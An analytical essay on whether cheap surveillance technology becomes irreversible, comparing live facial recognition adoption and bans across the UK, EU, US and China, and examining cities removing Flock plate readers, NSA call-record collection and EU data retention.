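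Human review doesn't catch every error. When police search for an unknown suspect, they often have the software return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and an innocent person may be arrested unless the officer rejects them all. Grother cites a 2015 experiment in which people often chose wrongly when they had to pick the right face, if it was there, from a list of eight. Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey both went to jail after police acted on false matches.

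### Whether AI agents can do the rest

Besides comparing two faces, an officer checking an alert may look up where the wanted person lives, whether that person is already in prison, or what other cameras recorded. An agent with access to those records could do much of this. If it cost the same $1 to $4 as Lermen's agents, clearing 1,000 alerts a day would cost $1,000 to $4,000 instead of $8,300. That is a guess, because finding a forum user's name is a different job from clearing an alert. Software is already better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, but it struggles with twins and blurred pictures, so an agent that relies on a program similar to the one that raised the alert might repeat its mistake. Grother thinks people may still be better at ruling out a match, for instance by noticing a mole that appears in only one photo.

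Linking records has become much cheaper too. A camera records a face but no name, a plate reader records a car but not its driver, and a data broker usually identifies a phone by a number. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that four places and times are enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. Anyone who knows four places where a person has been, and when, can therefore usually find that person's record with a database search and see where else they went. But using an agent to investigate everyone in a population of 340 million, at $1 to $4 each, would cost between $340 million and $1.4 billion, at least 10,000 times as much as the disks that hold a year of their movements. A large government could afford it once, but most watchers still have to choose whom to investigate.

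The cost of acting on the results has fallen least where an officer has to go in person. If two officers spend half an hour on each traffic stop, at $50 an hour each, 1,000 stops cost $50,000, six times as much as reviewing 1,000 alerts. Reviewers can often dismiss a false face match at a desk by comparing photos, but when the suspicion is about a car's route, stopping the car may be the only way to check. Acting costs almost nothing when nobody has to be sent out, such as when a speed camera system mails a fine, an airline's computer refuses a boarding pass, or an advertiser changes the price it offers.

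Organizations that use surveillance don't pay for all the harm their errors cause. When police stop a driver by mistake, the driver loses an hour and the department doesn't pay for it. The law can hold these organizations responsible. After the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, the FTC barred the company from using such systems for five years. In 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit over the arrest, enough to pay for 36,000 ten-minute reviews. But Williams spent a night in jail and had lawyers willing to take his case, while most people who are wrongly stopped for a few minutes never find out that a computer flagged them.

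## Whether the same technology leads everywhere to the same surveillance

Sensors, disks and software became cheaper for nearly every government at about the same time. Police chiefs in Glasgow, London, Boston and Frankfurt can buy the same face recognition software for about the same price. If price determines how much governments watch people, surveillance in these cities should become about equal, whatever their laws. If large differences last for decades, something other than price is causing them.

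Live face recognition is a good test. Officers point cameras at a street, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The technology now works well enough to be worth buying, but governments have adopted very different rules for it.

### England and Scotland

London's police first tried live face recognition in 2016 and South Wales Police in 2017, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. They used it rarely for years, but van deployments rose from 63 in 2023 to at least 256 in 2024, when police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces, about one for every 13 residents of England and Wales. Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, cites a consultancy's count of 613 deployments between 2015 and September 2025, 76% of them in the last two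 years.

Police in England are still expanding their use of live facial recognition. Statewatch's *England* reports that four regional forces first used it in the first half of 2026, and that London's police first used it at a protest that May. The government had already supplied ten vans, and in January it announced 40 more, enough for every force in England and Wales to have one. London's police scanned 1.7 million faces in the first four months of the year. That rate would amount to more than one scan a year for every two Londoners, though many scans are of the same people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force also plans to mount cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

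Price does not explain this timing well. Police could already afford trials in 2016, and nothing suggests that the price of the equipment fell by three-quarters between 2023 and 2024. Better accuracy probably helped, and so did politics. After the riots of summer 2024, the prime minister promised wider use and the Home Office began paying for vans.

Results seem to have mattered less. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces with live facial recognition, about 64 pence each, and made no arrests as a direct result. A trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests from 470,000 passers-by. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the year before. Like the early claims for street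 cameras, that figure lacks a comparison with similar places.

British courts have changed how police use live face recognition more than how much they use it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could deploy the cameras. Police forces then wrote more detailed rules, and in April 2026 the High Court upheld London's, which allow deployments at crime hotspots, at major events and other protective security operations, or where intelligence indicates a wanted person will be. Police had stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, near London Bridge and threatened him with arrest after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. But according to the court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants did not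 argue that live face recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether scanning millions of people to find a few is too much.

In November 2026 the government promised a law specific to the technology and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using it. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (Home Office, 2026) also lists "supporting adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies" among the government's aims for the law. England fits the pessimists' account fairly well, because the police adopted the technology first and lawmakers are now fitting rules around it.

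The Scottish Police Authority, which oversees Scotland's single police force, has confirmed that the force has not trialled, bought or deployed live face recognition. The force buys from the same vendors in the same currency as forces elsewhere in the UK, and the same human rights convention applies to it. It also searches photographs of suspects against a UK-wide police database, so it does not object to face recognition as such. But the Scottish Parliament examined the live version early. One of its committees concluded in 2020 that the police had no good reason to invest in it, and the Authority now expects a code of practice, impact assessments and a public consultation before it decides.

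Scotland may still adopt live facial recognition, only later than other places. Hay (2026), in *Live Facial Recognition*, writing as chair of the Authority's policing committee, stressed that it had not decided either way and guessed that a decision would take another 18 to 24 months. Biometric Update's *Will Scotland be the first nation to pass primary legislation* predicts no detailed business case before 2027. If Scotland then adopts the technology, its institutions will have delayed it by more than a decade. That is a real effect, but only a lasting one would refute practical irreversibility.

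### Bans and their exceptions

The European Union went further than Scotland and wrote a prohibition into law. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
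- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use, within 24 hours if the case is urgent.

How much this prohibits depends on how many countries pass such laws and how freely judges approve requests. The German state of Hesse passed one, and in July 2025 its police began using live face recognition around Frankfurt's main station to look for missing people, trafficking victims and terrorism suspects. The watchlist is short and a judge has to approve it, but the cameras scan everyone who walks past. Adding another category of suspect would require a change in the law but no new equipment.

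The AI Act is also much less strict about identifying people from recordings than from live video. Police may film a crowd and identify people afterward, usually with approval from a judge or official within 48 hours. This distinction protected people more when storage was expensive. Hungary showed how a government could use the looser rule. In March 2025 its parliament banned Budapest's Pride march and allowed police to use face recognition against people who attended banned assemblies. More than 100,000 people marched anyway, and police later said they would not pursue the participants. The size of the march probably protected them, since Hungary had the software and a law permitting its use.

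San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019. More than a dozen American cities followed, including Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon. Portland also barred private businesses from using it on the public. San Francisco, Oakland and Boston still had their bans more than five years later, though the software had become far more accurate.

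Other bans were soon loosened. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after a rise in murders. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, which the legislature gave, with conditions, a year later. Both reversals came when lawmakers became more worried about crime than about privacy, and neither followed a fall in price, so a diffusion theorist can't simply attribute them to cheap technology. They suggest that bans are weakest when crime rises.

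Police have also got around bans that remain in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run face searches for them at least five times, and officers in Austin, Texas, at least 13 times. For about two years, New Orleans police received phone alerts from a private group's network of more than 200 cameras that scanned faces continuously, which the city's rules did not allow. This lasted until reporters asked about it in 2025. City bans do not bind federal agents, and since 2025 immigration officers have been able to scan a person's face in the street with a phone app.

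These evasions are examples of substitution, but they differ greatly in scale. Five requests in five years is close to no surveillance, while continuous scanning by 200 cameras is more than most cities without a ban had. A ban seems to work best where the police can't use a camera network that someone else nearby already operates.

### Which governments buy

China is the obvious candidate for a government that adopted the technology without such limits. The market research firm IHS Markit estimated that in 2018 China had one surveillance camera for every 4.1 people and the United States one for every 4.6, a similarity one would expect as prices fall. But most American cameras belong to shops, offices and households that don't share a live feed with the police, while a Chinese government program, Sharp Eyes, set out to connect cameras in all important public places by 2020.

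Chinese law restricts private surveillance more than state surveillance. Rules in force since June 2025 forbid companies from making face recognition the only way to verify identity when another method would work, and require them to register once they hold face data on 100,000 people. Cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with a sign, conditions the police can easily meet.

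Within China, local governments face roughly the same prices and the same national law, yet they buy very different amounts of surveillance technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used this variation in *AI-tocracy* to study why governments want the technology. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between face recognition firms and police or other security agencies. They then matched these contracts to news reports of protests, demands and threats in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centered on a city. One contract, from Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

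When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. Based on the paper's averages, that is roughly 0.7 contracts more than the usual 1.7 a quarter. Purchases barely rose before the unrest, jumped just after it and then faded. Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could cause both unrest and purchases. To rule this out, the economists used only the unrest they could predict by combining the weather with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people gather, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software three months later. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The economists also report that weather that usually led to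 unrest caused less of it in prefectures that had already bought more face recognition for security, and that those prefectures later hired fewer police.

This is the best evidence that governments buy surveillance for political reasons and not merely because it is cheap. However, it comes from one autocracy, and its measure of unrest depends on what news sources reported.

The same team, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, then studied which countries import surveillance AI. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), they collected data on 1,636 deals made between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements. Among the 100 largest economies, strong democracies made an unadjusted average of 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for weak democracies and autocracies.

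Wealth explains much of that difference. The study therefore looks at pairs of countries and estimates how likely one is to sell a given technology to the other at all, controlling for the size of their economies and the distance between them. Weak democracies and autocracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to import other advanced technologies, such as drones and robots, but only half a point less likely to import surveillance AI.

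The buyer's type of government matters much more for sales from China. Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. American exports showed no such difference. Weak democracies and autocracies, but not strong democracies, were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. The typical contract was worth about the same whether the seller was Chinese ($22.5 million) or not ($21.5 million), but only about 5% of deals have a published value, so Chinese equipment could still have been a better bargain.

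A count of deals is also a rough measure of surveillance. It includes sales between businesses but excludes what a country buys from its own firms, and therefore most of China's purchases and many American ones. A bank's face scanner and a citywide police network each count as one deal.

Both studies undermine the idea that governments only respond to prices and do not influence them. Chinese firms that won a security contract after local unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Demand from a government that feared protests therefore improved what other governments could buy, so in this account the technology's spread begins with a political decision.

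Democracies can build surveillance systems with the same features that help authoritarian control in autocracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including Flock's plate readers, British face recognition vans and a Chinese police platform. They found the same features under both kinds of regime, including pooled government data, gaps in regulation and officers who ignored the required human checks, although they had expected the features to differ. But they chose systems with enough public documentation to study, only one from each country, and the six do quite different jobs. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether democracies build as many such systems as autocracies or use them as harshly.

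### East Germany

Price alone does not determine how much a state watches its people. East Germany came close to watching its whole population before computers made that cheap. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. It also had about 189,000 unofficial informants, so roughly one East German in 59 worked for it in some way.

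East Germany employed far more secret police per person than its communist neighbors, although they shared an ideology, had similar equipment and paid similarly low wages. Historians estimate that the Soviet Union had one full-time secret police employee for about 600 people, Czechoslovakia one for 870 and Poland one for 1,570. East Germany had nearly nine times as many per person as Poland. The Stasi also doubled its staff after 1970, when agreements with West Germany brought in more Western visitors and the government grew more anxious about them, which explains the growth better than any fall in the cost of spying.

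Cost still limited what the Stasi could do. If all 91,000 staff had spent 50-hour weeks only following people, in teams of five, they could have covered about 5,400 people around the clock, or 0.03% of the population. The Stasi relied instead on colleagues, neighbors and friends who were already near the target and collected information as a by-product of ordinary life, much as a phone network does now. Today, disks holding a year of location records for as many phones as East Germany had people would cost about $1,600.

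If paid like FBI agents, the Stasi's full-time staff alone would cost about $730 a year per East German resident. With that figure, the earlier model of a watcher's choice can be applied to governments if lawsuits, excluded evidence and lost votes replace the expected fine. The values below for the benefits and for these legal and political losses are invented.

| Government | Benefit per person a year | Legal and political cost | At $730 | At $50 | At $1 |
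|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears its own people | $1,000 | $0 | watches | watches | watches |
| Weak limits | $40 | $10 | doesn't | doesn't | watches |
| Strict limits | $40 | $60 | doesn't | doesn't | doesn't |

At $730, only the frightened government conducts surveillance. As the price falls, the government with weak limits starts to as well. The government with strict limits never does, even if surveillance is free. Once the price is near zero, further cuts have no effect, and the remaining differences between countries come from politics and law.

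The pessimists can accept all of this and still be right if the $60 legal cost doesn't last. Legal exceptions, a rise in crime or the public getting used to surveillance might reduce it to $30, and then the third government would start watching too. New Orleans looks like such a case. The disagreement is therefore about whether legal costs tend to fall once tracking is cheap, and comparing countries in a single year can't settle it.

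### What would tell the two readings apart

Someone would have to follow the same places long enough to see whether the differences in surveillance between them shrink. The useful measure is the number of faces per resident that police compare with a watchlist each year, recorded alongside the length of the watchlist, the price paid and the law in force. In 2024, police in England and Wales made about 0.08 scans per resident, and police in Scotland made none.

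If the diffusion explanation is right, surveillance in places with strict limits should rise toward the level in places without them as prices fall, mainly through new exceptions, and it should rarely drop back. If institutions determine how much surveillance is used, the gaps should persist as prices fall further, and use should change mostly when a law or a government does. British police took about seven years to get from first trials to rapid growth, so less than a decade of data would not be enough to tell a slow adopter from a place that has refused. Fifteen years of data from the first bans, or until about 2034, seems a reasonable minimum. That period should include at least one rise in crime in the cities that kept their bans, because New Orleans relaxed its ban when crime was rising.

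The record so far is mixed. Large differences in surveillance have lasted six to ten years between places that face the same prices, which is hard to explain if price determines how much surveillance a place adopts. But among the democracies described here, nearly every change since 2022 has been toward more live face recognition, which supports the pessimists.

Simply comparing cities with and without bans would overstate how much the bans reduce police use of face recognition. San Francisco's police said they were not using the technology when the city banned it, so the ban changed little, and a city whose police strongly want it is less likely to pass a ban. Places where an outside decision forced police to stop are more informative. South Wales Police suspended its deployments after losing in court in 2020 and later resumed them under rewritten rules, which suggests that a ruling about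 procedure does little more than delay use.

Secret use distorts the comparison in the same direction. Officers who break a ban have far more reason to hide their searches than police in a city without one, so official figures make the gap look wider than it is. New Orleans would have counted as a city with tight limits during the two years when its police were receiving live alerts. Researchers could correct for some of this by checking police statements against the vendors' logs, since the software records each search, and by asking neighboring agencies who they ran searches for. Neither method would detect searches by an intelligence agency that runs its own software.

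## Whether surveillance systems have been removed and stayed removed

Most American bans on face recognition came when police had hardly begun to use it. Removing a system that officers use every day is harder, but hundreds of American local governments have removed license plate readers since the start of 2025. Nearly all of them leased the readers from Flock Safety. The readers still worked when the governments gave them up, and officials who voted against them often agreed that they helped solve crimes.

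If surveillance is practically irreversible, we would expect these cities to lease readers from another supplier before long, or their police to get the same information another way.

### A network that is worth more when it is larger

A Flock customer can keep its camera records to itself, or let agencies in the same state or participating agencies across the country search them. With national sharing, an officer in Ohio looking for a stolen car can check cameras in Texas without calling anyone there. The size of the network is therefore central to its value, as TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) explains.

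If 5,000 agencies all share records with one another, each can search those of the 4,999 others, which makes about 25 million links between a searcher and a source. If 284 agencies leave, membership falls by 5.7% but the number of links falls by 11%, because each departure removes both a searcher and a source.

Police who only want to find a car once lose much less than that. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a wanted car drives through ten towns and each town's cameras have a 30% chance of reading its plate. The chance that at least one town spots it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. With five towns left in the network the chance is still 83%, and with two it is 51%. A dense network can therefore lose half its members and still find most stolen cars. But police trying to reconstruct where somebody has been lose a stretch of the route with each town that leaves.

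Departures from a shared network can also cause further departures, much as the pessimists argue that each adopter puts pressure on its neighbors to adopt. In October 2026 the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would let its contract expire, and called the readers "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. The police chief of Round Rock, Texas, gave the shrinking number of participating agencies as one reason for stopping in December, according to FlockAware's *San Diego begins removing Flock cameras* (2026), a post by the maker of an app that maps the cameras.

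### What the counts imply

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* lists agencies that have terminated, suspended or declined to renew a contract with Flock. By the end of August 2026, the group, which campaigns against surveillance, had counted 214 cities and counties since 2021. It dated 49 of these to 2021 through 2025, 75 to January through July 2026, and 90 to August.

Flock answered that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one and that more than 5,000 communities used its products, but it did not disclose how many customers it had added. If all 165 departures count as nonrenewals, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months. That would be surprising, because Axios' *Scoop* had already reported more than 5,000 communities earlier in the year, and a company that had since gained well over 1,000 customers would normally mention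 it.

Flock may use "nonrenewal" only for a contract that a city allows to run out. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing over plate readers in two cities, lists 30 cancellations for the first 22 days of October, 21 of which ended a contract early. If the same share applied from January to August, only about 50 of the 165 were nonrenewals in this narrow sense, and Flock's ratio would mean about 500 new cities.

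| January to August 2026 | If all 165 were nonrenewals | If about 50 were |
|---|---|---|
| New cities | 1,650 | 500 |
| New cities a month, on average | 206 | 63 |
| Net gain over eight months | 1,485 | 335 |
| Net change in August, when 90 left | +116 | −27 |

Flock grew over the eight months as a whole by either figure. But if the smaller figure is right and new customers arrived at a steady rate, it was already shrinking in August.

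The latest count, from the Institute for Justice, is higher. By 22 October it had listed 284 local governments that had cancelled plate reader contracts since the beginning of 2025. It leaves out places that only paused their readers or switched to another company, so it is stricter than Secure Justice's count, though it would also include contracts with other vendors. The list seems to count the city of Newburgh, New York, twice. It shows at least 59 cancellations for September, so governments kept cancelling after August, but perhaps more slowly.

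Even 284 is only about one in 18 of the communities Flock claims. Contracts also differ greatly in size. Josephine County, Oregon, gave up ten readers (Battaglia, 2026, *Josephine County drops Flock cameras over privacy concerns*), while San Diego gave up 500.

### Why cities left

Fear of immigration enforcement led to many of the early departures from Flock, a license plate reader company, especially in California, where state law forbids cities to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. According to Michigan Public (2026), Santa Cruz and several other Californian cities found that their records had reached Flock's national network without officials' knowledge. Flock had admitted in August 2025 to running a pilot program with US Customs and Border Protection. According to Berkeley PAB (2026), a report by a police oversight board, other Californian agencies made about 600,000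 unauthorized searches of Mountain View's data.

Cities outside California made similar discoveries. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) reports that a resident of the Texas city learned through a public records request that hundreds of outside agencies had been searching its data. Staff covered the camera lenses before the council voted.

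Police misuse of plate readers came up in both liberal and conservative places. A Washington Post investigation in August 2026 found more than 50 officers who had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing them, some for tracking former partners. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) catalogs more than 100 incidents, including wrongful stops. Chandler, Arizona, gave up its 40 readers after an audit found a use of the system that ordinary police work could not explain, the first such use in three years, according to the City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers* (2026).

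Money was a less common reason. Only four of the institute's 30 October entries mention it, although Itasca County, Minnesota, called its readers "easy money to cut" in September. Most of the October entries refer to privacy, public trust or pressure from residents, and none names immigration. The entries are one-sentence summaries by an opponent of the readers, so they are a rough guide to motives.

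State governments also forced some removals. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology. Florida banned license plate readers from land beside state roads, which ended the contracts in Panama City and Live Oak. In these cases, cheap tracking still depended on subsidies and permission to install poles.

### San Diego

San Diego has twice shut down a camera network. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with built-in sensors, which its Sustainability Department wanted for tracking traffic and free parking spaces. Police took more than a year to realize that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the immigrant rights group PANA reposted. Police began using the footage in 2018, residents objected, and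 by late summer 2020 the whole system was off.

The dispute also led to the TRUST Ordinance, which the council adopted in 2022. Under the ordinance, police need the council's approval for each surveillance technology, a Privacy Advisory Board reviews their requests, and the council votes every year on whether to continue. But in September 2023 the city signed a contract, without competitive bidding, with the streetlight company Ubicquia for 500 cameras with Flock's plate-reading software. The new network had a sixth as many cameras as the old one, but police could use it to look up any car by its plate.

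In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) advised the city council to stop using license plate readers until police had revised their annual report on them. It also found that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. A council committee unanimously set the advice aside a week later, and in December the full council voted 5 to 3 to keep the readers (KPBS, *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*).

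Police credited the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests, and pointed out that vehicle theft had fallen 20% between 2023 and 2024. The drop in theft is weak evidence that the readers worked, since the FBI estimated that vehicle theft fell by about 19% nationwide in the same year. Opponents pointed to an early failure that let other Californian agencies search the city's records. The mayor attributed it to a configuration error and said the city now audited the system weekly.

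That same month police signed a contract for another Flock product, Nova, without telling the board. Nova combines a department's dispatch calls, case files, video and other records with data from outside sources. The first year was a free trial, after which it would have cost $230,000 a year. Police told Axios that the ordinance exempts tools that only analyze data from technology the council has already approved. They also said that they had never activated Nova and no longer planned to. If the exemption is as broad as police believe, the ordinance covers sensing much better than analysis, and the price of analysis has fallen faster.

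In *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, council leaders LaCava and Lee (2025) asked the police to look for other vendors, but they were not yet trying to end plate reading. By October 2026 a council committee had voted to end the city's use of Flock, though the mayor could still veto such a decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*).

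Then the public learned that the department's internal affairs unit had used the readers to track one of its own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The police replied that their policy allowed this, and that internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct investigations. Two council members who had voted for the readers in 2025 withdrew their support. Together with a change of mind in October, this created a majority large enough to override a veto, and the mayor said he would not veto the decision. An audit for rule-breaking might not have caught this case, since by the department's account nobody broke a rule.

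On 16 November 2026 the San Diego City Council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to end the police's authorization to use Flock license plate readers. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) also reports this decision. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the council also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, but kept dozens of other police surveillance tools. By noon the next day all officers except two administrators had lost access. Flock confirmed that week that it had disconnected its services, and the city planned to start taking down the cameras on 7 December.

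San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a network of mounted plate readers. It did so after spending $3.5 million to install and activate the streetlight system, so past spending does not always keep a city's cameras running. The annual vote made the shutdown easier because opponents did not have to wait for the contract to expire. But the first shutdown lasted only about three years before the city signed a new contract, and a later council could approve readers again.

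### Tempe

Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its license plate readers on 26 August 2026, although there had been no local scandal. The city's monthly audits had found no misuse, and police credited the operations center that used the readers with more than 1,200 assists to investigations since the summer of 2024. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Mayor Corey Woods said the readers had helped officers but that "the risk of misuse is too great". Cave Creek, a more conservative town north of Phoenix, ended its own contract three hours later because it could not control its records once outside agencies had searched them.

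Cost is unlikely to explain Tempe's decision. Police ran 746 search sessions on the city's readers in one 30-day period, ABC15 reported that month. At that rate, they would run about 9,000 a year. The contract was worth $80,000. If that was the annual price, each session cost about $9, roughly the price of 11 minutes of an FBI agent's time in Bankston and Soltani's estimates.

Tempe had considered a replacement. In March its council approved a free 60-day trial of three license plate readers from Axon. Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, cites a local report that described the trial as a test of an alternative to Flock. In August the city decided against that too. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona Governor candidates address Flock cameras as cities drop the technology* reports that the mayor said the Axon trial would end. ABC15's *Multiple Valley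 communities end license plate reader program* reports more cautiously that Tempe is not looking for an alternative "at this time".

### Rival vendors, neighbors and private cameras

Other cities did switch vendors. On 3 December 2026 the council of Fresno, California, voted 7 to 0 for a five-year agreement with Axon that includes plate readers to replace Flock's. The new cameras must stay off until the council has seen a privacy policy. Drivers in Fresno will gain little privacy if Axon's readers work as well as Flock's. Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon, and Albany, California, turned down Motorola. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from installing any more without the council's approval.

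Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of cities that switched vendors. In early December, FlockAware's news page had 15 stories under ended contracts and two under changes of vendor. This may suggest that switching is the exception, but the page is small and new. Procurement also takes months, so some of the cities that ended contracts in August may not have chosen a replacement yet.

A city council cannot switch off neighboring agencies' license plate readers. San Diego deleted plate records after 30 days, but the county sheriff, Chula Vista and three other nearby cities may keep theirs for a year, and Escondido for two years. Chula Vista could therefore still hold a year of records on a San Diegan who commutes there. California sued another neighbor, El Cajon, for allegedly sharing plate data with federal authorities and with police in more than two dozen other states.

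Shops and homeowners' associations also lease license plate readers, and some let the police search the data. FlockAware's map, which relies on data from volunteers, showed 743 cameras in and around San Diego. If the map includes all 500 of the city's cameras, removing them will leave 243. Assuming the cameras see similar amounts of traffic, that would cut recording by roughly two-thirds, a large reduction even if police use the remaining cameras instead.

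Local votes to remove plate readers don't affect those run by private companies or the Border Patrol. Digital Recognition Network, a company that Motorola owns, collects plates with cameras on the cars of repossession agents, who drive around looking for vehicles whose owners have stopped paying. Documents that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained in 2019 showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement could search more than five billion plate records from private businesses. The Border Patrol has its own readers along highways.

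### Buying what a city no longer collects

Police can also replace plate readers with phone location data, which many free apps share with advertisers and data brokers resell. In 2022 the Associated Press revealed that a Virginia company, Fog Data Science, sold local police the ability to search location data from 250 million devices for as little as $7,500 a year. A town the size of Tempe could buy this service for a tenth of what it paid Flock.

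A plate reader records every car that passes, while a broker has location data only for phones whose apps report to it, and for some of them may have only a few points a day. Since 2021 Apple has required apps to ask before they track users across other companies' apps, which reduces what brokers can collect from iPhones. But brokers' data covers homes, clinics and places of worship as well as roads, and collecting it requires no poles, so a town's residents are much less likely to notice it.

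Federal agencies buy such data too. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought data from Venntel, and in 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that they had broken the department's privacy rules. ICE bought access to another location-tracking tool in 2025. Buying data lets agencies avoid the limits that courts place on demands for records, a gap that *Chatrie* left open.

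City councils that cancel their license plate readers have rarely dealt with data purchases, so their police may often be free to buy what they no longer collect. A law could close this gap. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass such a law.

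### The NSA's phone records

The plate reader removals are too recent to show whether a limit lasts, but three older programs are old enough. The National Security Agency ran the largest. From 2006 the agency collected records of Americans' calls in bulk under court orders. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Former contractor Edward Snowden revealed the program in June 2013. In January 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it knew of no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A law passed by Congress ended the bulk collection in November 2015.

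Phone companies then kept the records, and the agency had to ask a court for the calls of specific targets and the people in contact with them. Official reports give the results:

| Year | Targets | Call records received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million |

Those figures are large for so few targets, but under the old program AT&T alone began handing over 1.1 billion mobile call records a day in 2011, according to documents that reporters published in 2015. At that rate, the 2017 total equals about half a day of AT&T's records and is more than 99.8% below a full year of them.

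In 2018 the US National Security Agency deleted every call record it had received under the 2015 USA Freedom Act, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to have. It stopped collecting the records in early 2019, and its legal authority to do so expired in March 2020. No administration since has openly revived the program, although storing such records costs very little.

This is a strong counterexample to practical irreversibility, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the government hardly needed what it gave up. The replacement system cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation, so few people defended keeping it. Second, the government had substitutes. The New York Times reported that when the agency ended a similar program for Americans' email records in 2011, it had other ways to get much of the same information, including collection abroad.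 And under a program called Hemisphere, police and federal drug agents can have AT&T search its own call records, which go back to 1987. The shutdown removed one agency's copy of nearly everyone's call records, but the phone companies still hold the originals.

### The European directive and Baltimore's planes

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet providers to store records of everyone's communications, including the location of mobile phones, for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in April 2014 as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy.

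The annulment did not automatically repeal the national laws implementing the directive. Austria's constitutional court struck down its law within three months. Britain rushed through a replacement in July 2014. Germany passed a new law in 2015, but its regulator suspended enforcement in 2017 after a court ruled for an internet provider. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that member states may not require blanket retention to fight crime. In 2020 it allowed them to require it for a limited time if they face a serious threat to national security. France has since declared such a threat and renewed a one-year storage requirement every year.

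The same ruling therefore produced a lasting reduction in some countries and almost none in others. Pressure to restore retention continues, and in 2025 the European Commission began preparing a new EU law. Even where the duty to retain data ended, phone companies still produced location records and kept some for their own purposes, as Kamp would expect.

Baltimore's program was much smaller and ended more completely. In 2016 the company Persistent Surveillance Systems secretly flew a camera plane over the city for the police, until a magazine exposed it. The police brought the planes back openly for six months in 2020. The cameras photographed about 90% of the city every second during daylight, so analysts could follow the dot representing a person or car backward and forward in time from a crime. Private donors offered up to $3.7 million for the trial, or about $6 per resident.

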